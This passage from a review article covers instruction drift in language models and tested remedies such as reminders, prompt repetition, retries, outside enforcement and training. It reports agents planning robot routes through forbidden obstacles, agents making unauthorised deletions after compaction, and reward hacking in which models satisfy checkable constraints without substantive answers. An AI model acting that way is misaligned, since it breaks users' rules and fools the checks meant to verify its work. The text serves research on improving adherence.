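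The reminder sentence by itself therefore probably adds a few points, and most of the gain in the main experiment came from the other changes. A reminder might do more for a single constraint, but this test could hardly have detected a larger gain because adherence to one constraint was usually close to 100% already. Adding only the sentence to the original two-task prompts would settle how much it contributes.

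### Reminders during a conversation

In a long conversation, a reminder can get a model to follow an instruction from thousands of tokens earlier again. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Four judge models regularly rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54 across 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

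The researchers compared fixed reminders, given three times per conversation, with reminders sent only when the ratings had moved too far from their starting point. The last column shows how much each method slowed the decline once reminders could take effect:

| Content of the reminder | Timing | Final rating | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences pointing back to the persona | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
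| Two sentences pointing back to the persona | After drift | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona description | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona description | After drift | 12.9 | 38% |
| Correction of specific behaviours | After drift | 18.9 | 87% |

Sending reminders only after the model drifted had no detectable advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule. It also took more reminders, since the median conversation received four or five of the standard ones instead of three. Reminders that repeated the full description worked somewhat better than those that only referred back to it.

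The benefit of a reminder seems to be short-lived. The software deleted each reminder after one reply. Under the fixed schedule, ratings barely changed over intervals that included a reminder and fell by about five points over the others, though that drop includes the steep early decline before any reminders. A reminder that stayed in the conversation might help for longer, but the experiment didn't test this.

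The 87% result is promising but hard to interpret. A separate model saw which of the 18 rated symptoms had drifted and wrote instructions to correct them. The same 18 ratings then measured success, so the method may have improved the ratings more than the role-play. It also gave the role-playing model more information than the other reminders did, so the experiment can't show which part of the method helped.

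A persona is also vaguer than a rule that a program can check. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, tested ten kinds of checkable rule, such as answering in bullet points or never using a certain word. They built conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns in which the assistant followed the rule until it broke it once, five turns before the end. From then on, they applied a remedy whenever a reply broke the rule. These are the average rates of adherence in the final reply:

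| Remedy | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 46.4% |
| Repeat the rule | 63.3% | 77.6% |
| Explain the error and repeat the rule | 63.1% | 77.0% |
| Replace the bad reply with a corrected one | 63.6% | 52.4% |
| Explain the error, show a corrected reply and repeat the rule | 53.7% | 73.5% |
| Summarise the conversation and repeat the rule | 61.0% | 79.4% |

For Gemma 2, repeating the rule helped far more than removing the one bad reply. In 50-turn conversations, repetition raised adherence to formatting rules from 1.5% to 87.7%. Distance from the rule therefore seems to have mattered more in this model than imitation of a single bad reply. Imitation mattered more when the bad replies were consistent. In a related test, adherence depended more on whether all the earlier replies had followed the rule than on whether the rule appeared once or in every turn.

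Gemma 7B did worse when it was also shown a corrected reply. Robinette and colleagues attribute this to rules that ban words, because the explanations kept repeating those words. The summary worked well because the software restated the rule after it, which ordinary compaction often fails to do. Both models are from 2024, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

Even repeated reminders don't remove drift. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far the next-token probabilities of three open models diverged from GPT-4.1's while the models played customers with a set goal. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the divergence, but in some cases it grew again afterwards. They argue that drift levels off on its own. If $D_t$ is the divergence at turn $t$, they fit the line

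$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$$

When $b$ is negative, high values tend to fall and the divergence settles around $-a/b$. Reminders lowered that level from 20.4 to 17.6 in Llama 3.1 8B. But random fluctuation also makes $b$ negative, because an unusually high value is usually followed by a lower one, so the fit is weak evidence of a stabilising force. In Leins and colleagues' experiment, the ratings were still falling at turn 28.

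Software can also select which rules to keep repeating. In Hong and colleagues' Rhea method, a model classifies each user message as a "global instruction" or not, and the software keeps the global ones separate from the growing history. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026), a later paper on the method, gives an example in which every response had to begin with the letter r. Both with and without Rhea, the model followed the rule at turn 1 and broke it at turn 4. By turn 10, it followed the rule again only with Rhea. This is a single example, but it shows that a model can break a rule even when the software is designed to keep that rule prominent.

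### Repeating the whole prompt

Repeating the whole prompt is cruder than repeating only the instructions, but it doesn't require deciding which parts are instructions. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) describes sending the prompt twice in a row. Attention runs only backward, but every part of the second copy can draw on all of the first because it comes later.

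Across seven models and ten test set-ups, repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.3% to 97.3% on a test that asked for the 25th name in a list of 50. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, so the gain came from the repeated content. When the models reasoned step by step, only five of 28 comparisons improved and one got worse, perhaps because reasoning often starts by restating the question.

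Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *PARTREP* that repeating the whole prompt doubles the memory the model needs for it and quadruples the attention calculations for reading it. That hardly matters for a short request but can be prohibitive for a long document. Full repetition raised Qwen2.5 3B's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 66.9% to 68.5%, though accuracy fell on two of them. Repeating only the 15% of tokens that the model found hardest to predict raised the average to 68.3%. But this method might leave out a rule in plain, predictable words, such as "Use no commas", so it may not be a good way to protect constraints.

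These experiments measured whether answers were right, not whether responses followed rules about form. *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026) comes closer to testing the latter, because it repeated an instruction about the procedure a model should follow. Most of the improvement came from the first copy. A second copy removed 30.2% of the remaining failures, which would reduce a 20% failure rate to about 14%, and left accuracy unchanged. This benefit is similar in size to the reminder's effect on o4-mini and Llama in Mittal's test.

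### Stating the scope and the order

A reminder won't help much if the model has misread what the rule covers. A clearer version of the "Peace!" prompt, with its added summary, would be:

> [News article]
>
> Write two things, in this order:
>
> 1. A short summary of the article above.
> 2. A strange rap song about Alexander the Great becoming king of Macedon.
>
> The last word of your whole response must be "Peace!" Write nothing after it.

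Because the tasks are numbered in order, the model has no work left when it writes "Peace!" The words "whole response" make clear what the rule covers, and putting the article first keeps it from coming between the rule and the response. If the user wants the song first, the prompt should instead say that only the song ends with "Peace!" and ask for markers around the song, so that a program can check that part alone.

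The same approach works for the dog names. The instruction "List exactly three names as bullet points, then solve the problem in a paragraph with no list" makes extra list items, like those o4-mini added, much less likely.

This adds only a few dozen tokens, but the person writing the prompt has to know which reading they intend. Researchers haven't tested this rewrite of the "Peace!" prompt. The closest evidence comes from Goldstein and colleagues, who found that leading models followed rules explicitly scoped to a section almost as well after demands were added elsewhere in the document. Llama's "Binnacle" error shows that clear scope isn't always enough.

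### Separate calls and less material

The user could also send the song and the summary as separate requests and have a program join the answers, with the song last. The song request then contains no second task, so adherence should return to roughly what it was without added content, which is still below 100%. Mittal recommends splitting up complex formatting requirements but didn't test whether doing so helps.

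Splitting tasks into separate calls suits a rule that applies to only one task. If a rule applies to everything, such as a ban on commas, it has to appear in both calls, and the model has to follow it in both. Separate calls also cost more when both tasks need the same long document, and they can produce inconsistent answers when one task depends on the other.

Removing material avoids these problems when the material is actually irrelevant. Models edited documents better without the unneeded files in the test by Laban and colleagues, but those researchers knew which files didn't matter. An automatic filter has to identify the irrelevant material, and it may discard an instruction by mistake, as compaction does.

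### Checking the response and trying again

For rules that a program can check, software can reject a bad response and ask for another. If each attempt passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of a pass within $k$ attempts is

$$P(\text{pass}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 75%, allowing up to three attempts would raise the pass rate to 98.4% and take 1.3 calls on average, because most responses pass the first time. But failures on the same prompt often aren't independent. o4-mini wrote past "Peace!" in all three of Mittal's runs, although each run drew its articles afresh. With greedy decoding, a second attempt at the same prompt will normally produce the same response. If 75% of prompts always pass and 25% always fail, retries don't raise the pass rate.

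The second attempt should therefore differ from the first. The software could state which rule the response broke, reorder the tasks or split them. Robinette and colleagues found that explaining the error worked no better than repeating the rule, but they tested later replies in a conversation, not second attempts at the same reply. A simple rule may already contain all the information the model needs.

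A program can sometimes repair the response without calling the model again. For example, it could move a correctly written song below the summary. But a repair can pass the checker and still spoil the answer, as when software deletes every comma from a paragraph and leaves it hard to read.

Checks on the final text also miss violations of rules about how the model should do a task. *The Compliance Gap* gives the example of an instruction to read each file individually. A good summary of the files looks the same whether or not the model followed that instruction, so software that checks such a rule has to monitor the model's actions as well as its text.

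### Enforcing a rule outside the model

Checking an agent's actions afterwards may be too late, because a robot can't undo a collision. *SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write programs to control a robot arm. Each of 32 simulated tasks, such as putting a juice carton in a basket, had an obstacle, and the prompt included a rule that the robot must not move it. The agents often mentioned the obstacle in their reasoning but then planned a route straight through it.

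The researchers moved enforcement into software around the model:

1. An image-recognition model draws boxes around the target and the obstacle.
2. The language model proposes a route to the target.
3. A separate program rejects any route that passes within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it, and the language model has to propose another.
4. The software repeats the check as the arm moves and stops for a new plan if something goes wrong.
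5. If the obstacle is right beside the target, the gripper approaches from the side with the most clearance.

These are the results over 320 episodes per condition:

| Model | Rule enforced by | Avoided the obstacle | Completed the task | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Prompt only | 43.8% | 56.2% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Outside software | 86.9% | 78.8% | 73.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Prompt only | 34.4% | 50.0% | 18.8% |
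| GPT-6 Astra | Outside software | 91.9% | 81.2% | 78.1% |

The gains are large, and the newer model was no safer when the rule appeared only in the prompt. Xu and colleagues partly blame the growing context, which can reach tens of thousands of tokens before the arm gets near the obstacle, but they didn't vary its length. Another result suggests a different cause. When the obstacle was beside the target, giving GPT-6 Astra a library of stored skills reduced its rate of doing both from 30.6% to 11.9%. The agent had learned those skills in scenes without obstacles and tended to reuse them unchanged, so it seems to have followed an existing habit instead of the rule, as with commas in an arithmetic explanation.

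The added software also located the objects and gave the model a way to plan routes, which probably explains part of the rise in completed tasks, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement. Testing a version that supplied the object locations and the planning tool but never rejected a route would show how much the check itself contributes.

Outside enforcement also needs a rule that a programmer can define precisely. For "Don't delete anything until I confirm", an email program could refuse every deletion the user hasn't approved, even if compaction had removed the instruction from the agent's context. "Keep a formal tone" would be much harder to define. The guarantee is also limited by the accuracy of the program's measurements. In the robot study, the measurements were approximate, and about 8% of GPT-6 Astra's episodes still ended with the obstacle moved.

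### Training models to keep constraints

Developers now train models for this problem directly. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that without such training, over half of coding-agent tasks earned no reward because the model broke a system-message rule before anyone evaluated its code. The developers therefore added invented rules to existing programming tasks, so that the training examples showed a model solving the task while following the rules.

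Other developers use reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes training on 14,000 prompts with several constraints that a program can check, along with conversations in which the model must retain earlier instructions. The training data in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) includes long documents with distractors and prompts with many constraints. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes conversations in which a simulated user introduces, activates or revises rules at different points, and a response earns a reward only if it meets every rule in force. This all-or-nothing reward matches what users want, but it gives the model little to learn from when success is rare. A model that meets each of ten rules 80% of the time, independently, would earn a reward on only 11% of attempts.

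The Beam model's score on IFBench, a benchmark it hadn't trained on, rose by 24.7% during its instruction-following training. This is good evidence that training improves adherence to unfamiliar constraints, but it doesn't show whether training helps with added tasks or long conversations. A model can get better at following rules and still lose just as many points when someone adds a distraction. To test that, researchers would have to measure how much added material reduces compliance before and after training, using kinds of material the model hadn't trained on.

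Training on checkable constraints can also reward responses that satisfy the constraints without giving a substantive answer. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) warns of this problem and notes that widely used evaluations measure only whether the constraints are met. Its correction compares the model in training with two responses from the original model, one written with the constraints and one without, so that the training target reflects answer quality as well as adherence.

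### Remedies matched to causes

The evidence is uneven across the causes of failure. The last column lists tests that would fill the main gaps.

| Cause of failure | Remedy tested | Result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second task | Reminder format | 90–100% adherence, but with one task fewer | Reminder sentence alone, explicit scope, separate calls |
| Work left after a required ending | None | – | Putting the task with the required ending last |
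| Several constraints at once | General reminder | Gains of 1.7 to 5.8 points, possibly chance | A separate reminder for each constraint |
| Irrelevant input | Leaving it out | Document scores 2.8 to 8.4 points higher after 20 edits | Automatic filtering, scored for adherence |
| Fading attention | Attention steering | Gains of 5 to 11 points on IFEval with SpotLight | Whether fading attention caused the failures it fixed |
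| Long reasoning | Repeating the constraint after the reasoning | Joint compliance up from 43.8% to 59.3%, correct answers down from 70.0% to 63.8% | Stopping the reasoning early |
| Long output | Software that forces each section | Far longer texts | Adherence late in the text |
| Long conversation | Repeating the instruction | Persona drift slowed by 35% to 38%, and adherence up from 46.4% to 77.6% in Gemma 2 27B | Checkable rules in current models |
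| Lost in compaction | Restating the rule afterwards | Sessions with unauthorised deletions down from 30 to 13 in 100 | Software that blocks unapproved deletions |
| Stray instructions | Training to ignore them | Pass rates 3 to 16 points higher | Notes that people left in real documents |
| A rule the model mentions but doesn't act on | Route checks outside the model | Collisions avoided in 91.9% of episodes, up from 34.4% | The check without the planning help |
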